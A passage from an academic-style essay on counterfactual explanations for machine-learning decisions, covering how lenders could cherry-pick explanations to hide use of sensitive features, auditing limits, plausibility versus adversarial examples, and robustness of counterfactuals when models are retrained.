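Getting a chosen feature into an explanation was harder. Together, the ten methods used 62.1% of the features in a dataset for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks. These figures probably overstate how many features mattered, because one method changed about 74% of the features in each explanation, and many of those changes may have been unnecessary. The four methods that aim only for small changes together used 37.4% and 35.6%, respectively. The share used by all ten methods differed little between the two types of model but ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets.

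Brughmans and colleagues stress that disagreement doesn't make any of these explanations wrong, since each describes changes that alter the prediction. This is an advantage over importance scores, which can give conflicting answers to the same question. But counterfactuals make it easier for a provider to hide the use of gender. The provider only has to choose one that leaves gender unchanged, whereas SHAP gives every feature a number, so the provider would have to remove or distort the one for gender.

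### Cherry-picking, and whether an auditor can find it

It is easy to choose a convenient explanation, but proving that somebody has done so requires a standard for what they should have chosen. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, which would have favoured the explanation based on her sex.

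Their definition starts from a set of models and a set of search methods. An explanation is admissible for an applicant if applying one of the methods to one of the models returns it for her. Each random seed counts as a separate method. A utility function scores the explanations, for example by how few features they change, and a fixed tie-breaking rule turns the scores into a strict ranking. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1.

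Under this definition, whether an explanation is cherry-picked depends on the ranking, not on the provider's motives. If the lender's declared rule puts every explanation that mentions postcodes last, leaving out the postcode follows the rule and does not count as cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues assume the rule is sound and do not address whether it is fair. They do say that frequent ties are a reason to doubt a rule, which counts against ranking by sparsity for the invented lender.

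A provider can also choose the ranking rule after seeing the results. In one example from Hinns and colleagues, a 30-year-old woman on a temporary contract has five valid counterfactuals. The sparsest changes her income and gender. Another changes her income, contract and age. If the provider prefers to send the second, it can announce that it ranks explanations by distance after scaling the numerical features. The distances are then 1.025 for the explanation without gender and 1.044 for the one with it, so the explanation the provider prefers ranks first. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider omits the rule it really used. The invented lender could do the same by reading the four letters, picking the one about savings and then publishing the scaling in the table's last column.

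How much of this an auditor can detect depends on her access. An auditor with full access has the model, code, seeds and ranking rule that the provider says it used. One with partial access lacks some of these, often the seeds or the model itself. One with explanation-only access has only the explanations.

Hinns and colleagues tested the first two levels on the Adult dataset. To test full access, they used one random forest and ran DiCE's random search with ten seeds, which produced ten candidate explanations per person. Bob secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When he claimed to choose the nearest candidate, Alice reran his code on the first ten people in the test set and found that some of his explanations were not the nearest. When he claimed to choose the sparsest, she found no discrepancy in those ten cases, but in the first 100 she found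 eight in which another candidate changed fewer features.

Larger audits help against this lie. If 8% of all cases would expose Bob, an audit of ten random cases would miss him 43% of the time, but an audit of 36 would miss him only about 5% of the time. Larger audits help less if he has time to look for a rule that fits everything he has already sent out.

In the experiment on partial access, Hinns and colleagues tested whether hiding features detectably changes the explanations. They varied the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of the search 50 times, and ran each variation twice, once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive ones frozen. This gave 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so longer explanations were an unreliable sign of concealment.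 Distance and resemblance to real data were similarly unreliable.

The result depends partly on the search method. DiCE's random search stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so freezing some features can help it avoid unnecessary changes. With an exact search, such as MACE from the previous section, freezing features could never produce a closer counterfactual, and there would be no favourable seeds to pick from when reporting results. The distance measure would still have to be chosen. Hinns and colleagues also found that switching between DiCE's search methods made more difference than changing the seed within one method.

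They prove that an auditor with access only to explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if the models, methods and utility function are unrestricted. If every model and method is allowed, any explanation can be produced by some combination of them, so every explanation is admissible. To clear a provider, the auditor would have to show that no admissible explanation ranks higher than the one given, and no general procedure can do that.

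These assumptions are extreme, since they allow even methods that ignore the model. Hinns and colleagues soften the conclusion in a remark after the proof. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the list of possible explanations is normally finite, although enormous. If a provider's ranking is known, finding one explanation ranked above the one it gave shows that it did not follow the ranking, but confirming that it did could require checking the whole list. They conclude that detection is logically possible but infeasible in almost all realistic settings.

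They also describe an exception. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, which gives income the same weight for everybody. Refused applicants compare letters and find that a low-earning woman needed a higher income while a high-earning man needed a lower one. No such model could have produced both explanations. If applicants know a limit on the model's complexity, they can therefore detect a false account of where the explanations came from.

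Their recommendations aim mainly to limit the choices left to providers. Software developers should let users control every seed. Providers should publish their full procedure, including settings, seeds and the amount of computation, preferably counted in evaluations because running times vary with the hardware. Where randomness is unavoidable, they suggest declaring seeds in advance or aggregating results over many seeds. Auditors should rerun the procedure and test how sensitive it is to these choices, and regulators should agree on standard procedures for each field.

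### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply, from Miller's review, is that no explanation needs to include everything. This answers the claim that non-uniqueness makes counterfactuals false, because all four letters to the applicant are true. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who selects the explanation. Brughmans and colleagues borrow a distinction between cooperative settings, in which both sides want the same thing, and adversarial ones, in which they don't. Doctors and patients are usually in a cooperative setting, but a bank and an applicant who might sue it are in an adversarial one. Even if selection is generally harmless, the party with something to hide should not do the selecting, at least if a true but selective letter can mislead its reader.

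The second reply is to show several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues already suggested that a varied set might often help more than the closest one. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE to find such sets. Its original search looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{loss}(c_i)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}.$$

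The first term, the loss, pushes each candidate across the decision boundary, the second keeps the candidates close to the applicant, and the determinant of the matrix $K$ rewards differences between them. For two candidates a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1-1/(1+d)^2$. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart.

In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time. Restarting an ordinary search from random points did much worse on ProPublica's COMPAS data, where most of the ten were duplicates or invalid. The diverse sets were further from the original person, but they sometimes revealed what a single explanation could have hidden. One defendant's set showed that the model, which Mothilal and colleagues had trained themselves, would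 have granted bail if the defendant had been Caucasian, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) calls DiCE the de facto standard for diverse sets, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) restates DiCE's objective in work that adds expert knowledge.

A diverse set can still leave out the postcode. Suppose the lender will send two of the four letters and uses the distances in the table's middle column. With DiCE's usual weights, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$, the best pair is an income of 36 and postcode group 1. If the lender instead picks the two letters that differ most from each other, they give an income of 45 and savings of 20, and neither mentions the postcode.

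Diversity has no single definition either. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) reports three measures: the determinant, the average distance between counterfactuals and the smallest distance between any two. They mostly showed the same trends. But DiCE's determinant scores all lay between 0.886 and 0.989 on four datasets, while its average distances ranged from 8.2 to 38.6, so the determinant barely changed even where the spread differed greatly.

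DiCE also lets users freeze features that a person cannot change. This is sensible if the purpose is advice, since applicants would not want to be told that they needed to be a different race. But a lender can use the same setting to keep race out of every explanation, and can defend this as consideration for the applicant.

Showing every counterfactual would remove the choice, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist, because someone with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the model. For the invented lender, four letters would be enough to reveal most of its rules. Brughmans and colleagues add that a long list might overwhelm applicants. They also consider merging many counterfactuals into one summary, but different merging methods might also produce conflicting summaries. They favour documentation that a third party reviews.

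Requiring the lender to fix a public rule in advance, with a tie-breaker, an exact search and no free seeds, would prevent it from choosing an explanation applicant by applicant. The auditor could then feasibly check each letter against the rule. But the lender can still try out several rules on last year's applicants and commit itself to the one that rarely mentions postcodes. Under the scaling in the table's middle column, this applicant would always get the income letter instead of the postcode letter, without anybody breaking the rule. Somebody other than the lender therefore needs to set the rule, as Hinns and colleagues recognise when they ask for standards in each field. Even a good standard would choose one distance for everybody, however hard the changes are for a particular person.

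A standard for choosing explanations is also an indirect way to find out whether the model uses postcodes. An auditor who can query the model can test this more directly by switching the postcode group for every past applicant, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many decisions change. This test can miss cases where the postcode matters only in combination with another change, but it doesn't depend on which letters the lender sent. The applicant could run the same test on her own case if the lender let her submit a second form with a different postcode.

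## Counterfactuals that do not resemble real data

A lender that follows a fixed public rule can still give an applicant an odd explanation. If the rule is to report the smallest total change in income and savings, an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 will be told that she would have got the loan with an income of 36. The model does approve that input, but it refuses her at 38. If none of the lender's past customers had an income between 36 and 37 and savings of 6 or less, then no customer with those finances ever repaid a loan, and the approval comes from how the model happened to fill a gap in its data.

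Researchers call such a counterfactual implausible. Plausibility here means how closely the changed input resembles real cases of the target class (in this example, customers who repaid), not how convincing readers find the explanation.

### Why the nearest point is often a strange one

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) explains why the nearest counterfactual often doesn't resemble real data, at least for images. A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit consists of 784 numbers. Nearly all combinations of 784 numbers look like noise, and real digits occupy a tiny part of the space (the data manifold). The classifier must give every combination one of ten labels, although its training data doesn't cover most of them. Real sevens are also far from real nines. A search that starts from a nine and looks for the closest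 input labelled "seven" will therefore probably find one long before it gets near a real seven, in a region where the model's labels are unreliable.

Unrealistic counterfactuals are less of a problem in tables with a few meaningful columns. Freiesleben suggests that models extrapolate better there, and that changing only one or two features usually leaves the relations between the others intact. Strange results still occur, as when Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals for law students. They had coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the closer result. The search still returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 until they rescaled the distance.

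A simple range check would reject a grade average of −1.6, which no student has, but a similar check would accept an income of 36, because plenty of people earn that much. Only a comparison with the data or with the model's outputs for nearby inputs would show that the approval at 36 is odd.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. DeepFool, a standard method of attack, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

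The mathematics supports them. Suppose that a lender's score is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and that it approves applicants with a score of 0 or more. The shortest route to the decision boundary runs in the direction of the weights $w$, and the nearest point on the boundary is

$$x'=x-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If the score is three times income plus four times savings minus 160, an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores −50. The squared length of $w = (3, 4)$ is 25, so the formula adds 6 to her income and 8 to her savings, bringing her score to 0. DeepFool takes this step, and for a curved score it repeats it with a new linear approximation until the label changes. Wachter's search, with ordinary squared distance, approaches the same point as $\lambda$ grows.

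In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks return the same point, and bounded the distance between the points in other cases. They then ran both on census and criminal-justice data, ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings from the attacks with those from the counterfactual searches. For methods of the same type, the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means the same order. They also ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are "tricking their own models".

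Wachter and colleagues noted that adversarial attacks on images tend to change many pixels a little, whereas a useful counterfactual changes a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original, and that counterfactuals for images would need more research before anyone could rely on them.

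However, realism does not cleanly separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Some attacks make adversarial examples look natural by using a generative model, which produces new cases resembling its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that one such attack and one method for realistic counterfactuals solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and every feature is allowed to change.

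Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what their features mean to people. On this view, "Your income would need to be higher" is an explanation, while a list of 784 slightly altered pixel values is not. Freiesleben replies that tabular data with meaningful features can also be attacked. In his example, an applicant tricks a bank by claiming two more pets than she has, because the model uses the number of pets and nobody checks it.

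He proposes instead that an adversarial example must be misclassified. An image classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, since for any picture of a three there is some closest picture that it labels a nine, but it would have no adversarial examples. The two concepts therefore differ, even if one search procedure finds both.

By this criterion, the letter's counterfactual about an income of 36 is also an adversarial example if someone with that income and savings of 5 would default, because approving her would be a mistake. It is an ordinary counterfactual if she would repay. The lender cannot tell which it is because it has no data on such people. In both cases, it is true that the model approves her at 36.

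### Testing whether a counterfactual connects to real cases

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) devised a test that does not need the true label of the new input. They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if a continuous path $h$ connects it to a training case $a$ that the model correctly puts in the same class, without crossing the decision boundary. Formally, $h(0)=a$, $h(1)=e$ and $f(h(t))=f(e)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1.

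Suppose a past customer with an income of 48 and savings of 5 repaid her loan, and the model approves her. A counterfactual income of 45 is justified because the model approves every income between 45 and 48. An income of 36 is not justified, as long as the postcode stays fixed, because refusals surround the small approved area that contains it.

Nobody can query every point on a path, so the practical version uses a chain of points with the same output, each less than a small distance $\epsilon$ from the next. The following procedure measures the risk around one person.

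1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the other class, and take the ball around the person that just reaches it.
2. Sample many random points in the ball, run the model on them, and keep those that get the other output.
3. Group points that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. The group that contains the training case is justified.
4. Widen the ball to the next such training case and sample the added layer, to see whether the remaining groups now connect to a real case. Repeat until every group has either connected or stopped growing.

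For the invented applicant, let distance be the total change in income and savings. The customer with an income of 48 is 18 away. Within that distance, the model approves applicants in three separate regions: incomes of 45 or more, savings of 20 or more with an income of at least 30, and the quirk. Step 3 connects the high-income region to this customer. If the next nearest customer has an income of 30 and savings of 24, step 4 connects the high-savings region to that customer. No step connects the quirk to a customer. Within the same distance, the three regions have areas of 9, 4.5 and 6, so the quirk makes up about 31% of the approved area.

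The result depends on $\epsilon$ and on how the distance treats categories. If the postcode may vary and a change of postcode group counts as a distance of 1, any $\epsilon$ above 1 lets the chain jump from group 0 to group 1 at an income of 36. The model approves everyone in group 1 with an income of at least 30, so the quirk would then count as justified.

Laugel and colleagues ran the procedure on random forests of 200 trees. The share of test cases with at least one unjustified point nearby was 37% on an artificial dataset of two half-moons, 41% on iris flower measurements, 63% on Boston house prices and 81% on ProPublica's recidivism data. With a support vector machine, which has smoother boundaries, the share for Boston house prices fell to 29%.

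These are the percentages of people who have an isolated pocket somewhere near them, and a search may well miss the pocket. In a second test, Laugel and colleagues ran three published search methods on only the cases in which more than a quarter of the sampled points were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified, depending on the dataset and the method. On the recidivism data, where pockets were most common, at least 94% were justified.

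The figures are also from 2019, on small datasets and mostly with one kind of model. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues found that 17.8% of counterfactuals on the iris data were unconnected, but they had deliberately set up the classifier to produce isolated regions. They also measured the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real case of its class, relative to the usual gap between real cases. For one flower, two search methods scored 0.82 and 12.98, so the choice of method can matter as much as the model.

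A counterfactual connected to real data may still not look real. Laugel and colleagues mention that adversarial examples seemed to pass the test for connection in their ongoing experiments. Later work on neural networks has mostly measured distance from real cases. Its main finding, in the experiments described below, is that plausibility depends heavily on how developers trained the model.

### The model really does approve an income of 36

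Laugel and colleagues object that an unjustified counterfactual results from an artefact of the classifier instead of knowledge in the data. They say a physician would find an explanation useless, if not dangerous, if it were not based on existing medical cases. But a counterfactual explanation is supposed to explain the model, and an accurate description of the model should include any artefacts it contains.

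If the lender filters out unrealistic inputs, its letter will wrongly give 45 as the nearest income that would be approved, and nobody at the lender will learn about the quirk. With the unfiltered letter, an engineer who wonders why 36 is enough can try 38, see a refusal and repair the model. Freiesleben makes the same point about adversarial examples, which help people understand a model by showing where it fails.

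Freiesleben reports that Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the class well in the training data but that people do not use. If that is right, a strange-looking counterfactual shows what the classifier relies on, and a natural-looking one would hide it. Other researchers dispute this explanation and attribute adversarial examples to the near-linear behaviour of many networks, or to decision boundaries tilted so that they run close to the data.

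This reply seems to me to defend the counterfactual's truth completely, but it doesn't make the letter good advice. An applicant who reads the letter and raises their income to 38 gets another refusal. The model's output for a grade average of −1.6 is real, but it will never affect a student. The engineer should see the strange counterfactual, but the applicant needs a different one or a warning.

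### What realism costs

The usual way to get a realistic counterfactual is to use a second model that has learned what real cases look like. REVISE, a method by Joshi and colleagues (2019), uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and reconstructs the case from them. The search changes these numbers instead of the applicant's data. After each change, the autoencoder turns the numbers back into a full case, and the black box classifies it.

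The search can only return cases that the autoencoder can produce. If the autoencoder never produces somebody with an income of 36 and savings of 5, the search will miss the quirk and return something like an income of 46. A lender whose model has the quirk and a lender whose model doesn't could then send the same letter, and the reader would learn more about typical customers than about either model. This is not the approximation error that Rudin criticizes, because the black box still determines whether a counterfactual is valid.

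*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* illustrates the problem with a picture of a nine. Its classifier is a simple neural network that labels over 90% of test digits correctly. Three methods each alter the picture until the network calls it a seven:

- Wachter's method returns a picture that is almost indistinguishable from the original nine.
- A method by Schut and colleagues (2021), which looks for inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence, returns something that looks like an adversarial example.
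- REVISE returns a picture that looks much more like a real seven.

The network gives all three a very high probability of being a seven. Because all three are valid, they have full fidelity, so fidelity cannot be used to tell which best explains the network. The paper therefore proposes another standard. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class.

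An ordinary classifier does not come with such a distribution, but one can be constructed from its scores. Before a network reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The paper defines the energy $E_\theta(x\mid y^+)$ of an input $x$ as the negative logit for the target class $y^+$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and treats inputs with low energy as likely members of the class. To draw samples, it starts from random values and repeats the step

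$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j.$$

The gradient term moves the input towards a higher score for "seven", and the random noise $r_j$ keeps the runs from all ending at the same place. The step size $\epsilon_j$ shrinks with each step. After many steps, the resulting samples show roughly what the network treats as a seven. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness score is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility score is its average distance from real training cases of the target class.

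ECCCo, the method that the paper proposes, searches for a counterfactual $x'$ by minimising

$$L(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{cost}(x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The loss $L$ and the cost of the change work as in Wachter's search. The energy term keeps the counterfactual close to what the network has learned about the class. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find the labels the model cannot reasonably exclude for an input. The penalty grows with the number of such labels. ECCCo needs no model of the data and draws no samples during the search.

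The paper tests ECCCo on eight datasets. The table gives its results on California housing data for a group of ordinary classifiers and a group of joint energy models, which are trained both to classify cases and to generate realistic ones. Lower is better in both columns.

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
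| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful by this measure and by far the least realistic. For the joint energy models, this conflict between faithfulness and realism nearly disappears. REVISE's counterfactuals are realistic for both groups, so they don't show that one group has learned the data much better than the other. The paper concludes that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data. These numbers fit that claim, although averages from a few kinds of network are limited evidence for an "if and only if".

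Some of the gains are small. On the handwritten digits with a simple network, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is 0.243 and Wachter's is 0.247. ECCCo also minimises the same energy that generates the samples for the score, so it is likely to score well. Average distance is a crude measure of resemblance. If real cases lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the empty centre scores better than a point on the circle, because its average distance from the real cases is 1 rather than about 1.27.

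### Whether this is faithfulness

ECCCo's standard concerns what the model treats as typical of a class, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg's concerns the model's reasoning process. Wachter's barely altered nine scores badly because it is far from what the network treats as a typical seven. Yet it reveals an important fact, that a change almost nobody can see is enough to make the network classify this nine as a seven. It is arguably the best of the three pictures at explaining why the network did not classify the original as a seven. Likewise, if the invented lender's model gave a barely sufficient score at an income of 36 and a much higher one at 80, ECCCo's standard would favour 80 and steer the search away from the quirk.

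Taking the energy from an ordinary classifier also poses a technical difficulty, because a network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10, but the energy is −2 in one case and −12 in the other. Adding the same amount to all the logits at one input, and a different amount at the next input, would leave every prediction unchanged but would change the samples, and with them the counterfactuals that count as faithful.

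Two networks that agree on every probability can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Faithfulness may well depend on more than outputs, but the two bank programs in the previous example, which had the same outputs, differed in how they reached their decisions. Here the difference is an amount added to all the logits, which cancels out before the network reaches a decision. Ordinary training does not directly constrain this amount, whereas a joint energy model is trained to use it to represent how common different inputs are. The definition thus makes good sense for joint energy models and much less for the ordinary classifiers that most people want to explain.

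So the definition captures something narrower than faithfulness, and "typicality under the model" would be a better name for it. It can still distinguish between valid counterfactuals with equal fidelity, and it can show that a network has learned poorly what its classes look like. But it can't be used for many models, because drawing the samples requires gradients, which rules out decision trees and the invented lender's list of rules.

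### Changing the model instead of the explanation

If an implausible counterfactual correctly reports a flaw in the model, the obvious remedy is to fix the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating counterfactuals while the network is still learning. In each round, the procedure picks some training cases, chooses a different class for each, and searches for counterfactuals that the current network would assign to that class. It then uses them in two ways.

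The training uses finished counterfactuals, which the network assigns to the new class with enough confidence, as bad examples of that class. It lowers the energy of real cases and raises the energy of the counterfactuals until the two become hard to tell apart. It uses unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount, as adversarial examples, and the network learns to keep giving them their original label. Altmeyer and colleagues thus separate adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, while Freiesleben separates them by misclassification.

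Altmeyer and colleagues compared the resulting networks with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets and reported that implausibility fell by up to 90%. That figure comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles and a measure that compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with that of the real data. The older measure, average distance, fell by 59% on the same dataset. Average distance fell by 10 to 11% on three of the four real tabular datasets (house prices, credit-card defaults and financial distress), with no detectable change on the fourth, the Adult census data. They suspect that Adult's many categorical features made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. The distribution measure improved by 25 to 63% on the four tabular datasets, but was too noisy to interpret for handwritten digits.

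Counterfactual training can also make a network depend less on features that people cannot change. The procedure leaves out differences in those features when it compares counterfactuals with real cases, so plausible changes must come from other features. With age frozen, valid counterfactuals required 66% less change on the financial-distress data and 44% less on the housing data, but 18% more on the credit-card data. With the top and bottom rows of pixels frozen, counterfactuals for digits required 35% more change. The average reduction over all nine datasets was about 18%. The network for financial distress had the largest reduction but became more sensitive to age, with a median score of 0.71 against 0.16 for the conventional network.

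Altmeyer and colleagues chose a weak baseline to isolate the effect of their method, and they do not claim that it represents data better than joint energy models do. They also report that the networks became more robust to adversarial examples, which is expected because the networks were trained on them.

Counterfactual training avoids the trade-off between realism and accuracy because it changes which counterfactuals are true. If similar training removed the invented lender's quirk, the model would refuse the applicant at 36, and a letter naming an income of 45 would be realistic and correct about the nearest approval. But only the developer can retrain a model, so this approach does not help an auditor who has to explain an existing one. Rudin also wants developers to change their models, but to ones that people can understand, and a network is still a black box after counterfactual training.

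## Counterfactuals when the model or the applicant changes

Suppose the invented lender retrains its model on another year of loans. The new model no longer has the quirk, and the income needed for approval on income alone has risen from 45 to 47. The other rules stay the same. The applicant with savings of 5 has meanwhile raised her income from 30 to 36, as the lender's letter suggested, but the new model refuses her. It would refuse her even with an income of 45. If she had kept her income at 30 and built up savings of 20 instead, she would get the loan.

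Each of these counterfactuals was true when the lender computed it. But a search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so its answer usually lies close to the boundary, and a small shift in the boundary can put it on the wrong side. Retraining on new data shifts the boundary because different weights now fit best. The boundary can also move when the data stays the same, because neural networks start training from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different networks. These networks may be equally accurate and still decide some cases differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

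### How often retraining breaks a counterfactual

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, trained linear models and random forests on two credit datasets. They computed counterfactuals for one model and checked whether they still worked on other models whose error rates were within 5 percentage points of the first. Two of their search methods looked for small changes, and a third used a variational autoencoder to stay close to real data, as REVISE does. The autoencoder's counterfactuals stayed valid more often on almost every model, but required larger changes.

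One borrower had paid three bills 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late, and four more than 90 days late. One of the small-change methods recommended two payments 30 to 59 days late and two 60 to 89 days late. The autoencoder method recommended no late payments. An equally accurate model seems more likely to reject a borrower who followed the first recommendation than one who followed the second.

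In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues measured the problem in neural networks. For each dataset they trained a base network, computed counterfactuals for it, and tested them on 100 retrained networks. In one set of runs they changed only the random seed, and in the other they kept the starting weights and removed one training case. The table shows how often a retrained network's output at the counterfactual differed from the base network's, for a search that minimises straight-line distance and for an autoencoder method. HELOC is a dataset on home-equity credit.

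| Dataset | Smallest change, one case removed | Smallest change, new seed | Autoencoder, one case removed | Autoencoder, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% | 56% | 20% | 35% |
| HELOC | 55% | 61% | 5% | 15% |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 2% | 20% |
| Foetal heart monitoring | 48% | 49% | 0% | 6% |

On a seizure dataset, another small-change method failed 94% of the time in both sets of runs. The model changed much less in these runs than it would in a real lender's update, which usually adds a lot of new data.

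Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, studied larger changes. They trained one model on an original dataset and another, with the same settings, on a later or different dataset. They then counted how many of the first model's counterfactuals received an unfavorable decision from the second. The dataset pairs were bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German credit data before and after correction.

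Failure rates varied widely across datasets, models and search methods. On the bail data, with Wachter's search, 98% of counterfactuals failed for logistic regression and 91% for a small neural network, but only 0.13% for a larger network and 0.46% for boosted trees. All four models were at least 94% accurate, so high accuracy did not guarantee a low failure rate. On the credit data with a support vector machine, every counterfactual from one search method failed and none from Wachter's did. Failure rates on the school data ran from 30% to 100%, but each country had fewer than 130 students, and replacing Jordanian data with Kuwaiti data is a bigger change than a routine update. These figures don't establish a typical failure rate, but they show that a lender cannot assume its own rate is low.

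### Whether a larger change is a safer one

An obvious remedy is to recommend a larger change. Rawal and colleagues prove that this helps on average under simple assumptions. Suppose that the boundary is a straight line, that counterfactuals overshoot it by distances that follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\rho$, and that retraining moves the line outwards by $\delta$. The share of counterfactuals that fail is then

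$$1-e^{-\rho\delta}.$$

If the threshold rises by €2,000, about 86% fail when the average overshoot is €1,000 of income, but only 18% fail when it is €10,000.

Black and colleagues show that the argument fails for neural networks because their boundaries bend, so moving away from one part of the boundary can bring a person closer to another. With the invented lender, for example, an income of 36.9 is further from the applicant's 30 than 36.5 is, but closer to the refusals that begin just above 37. In the experiments, the size of a change explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on HELOC and 6% or less on the other five datasets. Counterfactuals that remained valid tended to require larger changes than the smallest available, but making a larger change did not reliably keep a counterfactual valid.

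Robust search methods therefore look for a safe place to land. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which it describes as the first attempt to generate recourse that survives shifts in the model. (Recourse is an action that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.) ROAR looks for the closest counterfactual that remains valid after the worst change within a limit on how far the model's weights can move. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object that a network's weights can change drastically while its predictions on real cases hardly change at all. Their own method, T-Rex:I, examines the outputs around a counterfactual instead:

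1. Find a counterfactual $x$ with any search method.
2. Draw $k$ random points $x_1,\dots,x_k$ around it from a normal distribution. The experiments used 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 0.1, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. Run the model $m$ on these points and compute the score

$$\hat R(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(x_i)-|m(x)-m(x_i)|\bigr).$$

4. If the score is below a chosen threshold, move $x$ a small step in the direction that raises the score, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

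The first term raises the score when outputs in the neighbourhood are high, and the second lowers it when they vary. Suppose a model's output is 0.6 for a counterfactual and 0.9 and 0.3 for two neighbours. The average is 0.6 and the average difference is 0.3, so the score is 0.3. A counterfactual with an output of 0.8 and neighbours at 0.85 and 0.75 scores 0.75.

Hamman and colleagues tested the results on 50 networks retrained from new starting weights. Distance in the table is the total change over all features.

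| Dataset | Smallest change: distance | Still valid | T-Rex:I: distance | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.40 | 38.8% | 1.02 | 98.2% |
| German credit | 1.42 | 58.8% | 4.81 | 98.0% |
| Foetal heart monitoring | 0.21 | 74.6% | 1.11 | 100% |

They say that T-Rex:I can improve robustness without requiring significantly larger changes. That is fair in comparison with ROAR and Black and colleagues' robust method, which both required larger changes on all three datasets. But with T-Rex:I, an applicant would still have to change her data between 2.5 and 5.3 times as much as the smallest change that would get her approved. On HELOC, only 51.1% of the counterfactuals that used the closest real person whom the model approves survived, so a realistic counterfactual is not necessarily robust.

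### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in the paper's title applies to a stricter score, $R$, which replaces the observed difference $|m(x)-m(x_i)|$ with $\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert$. Here $\gamma$ is an upper limit on how much the output of any retrained model can change per unit of distance. If $\gamma_m$ is the same limit for the original model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random points, and $M$ is the retrained model, then for a margin $\epsilon$

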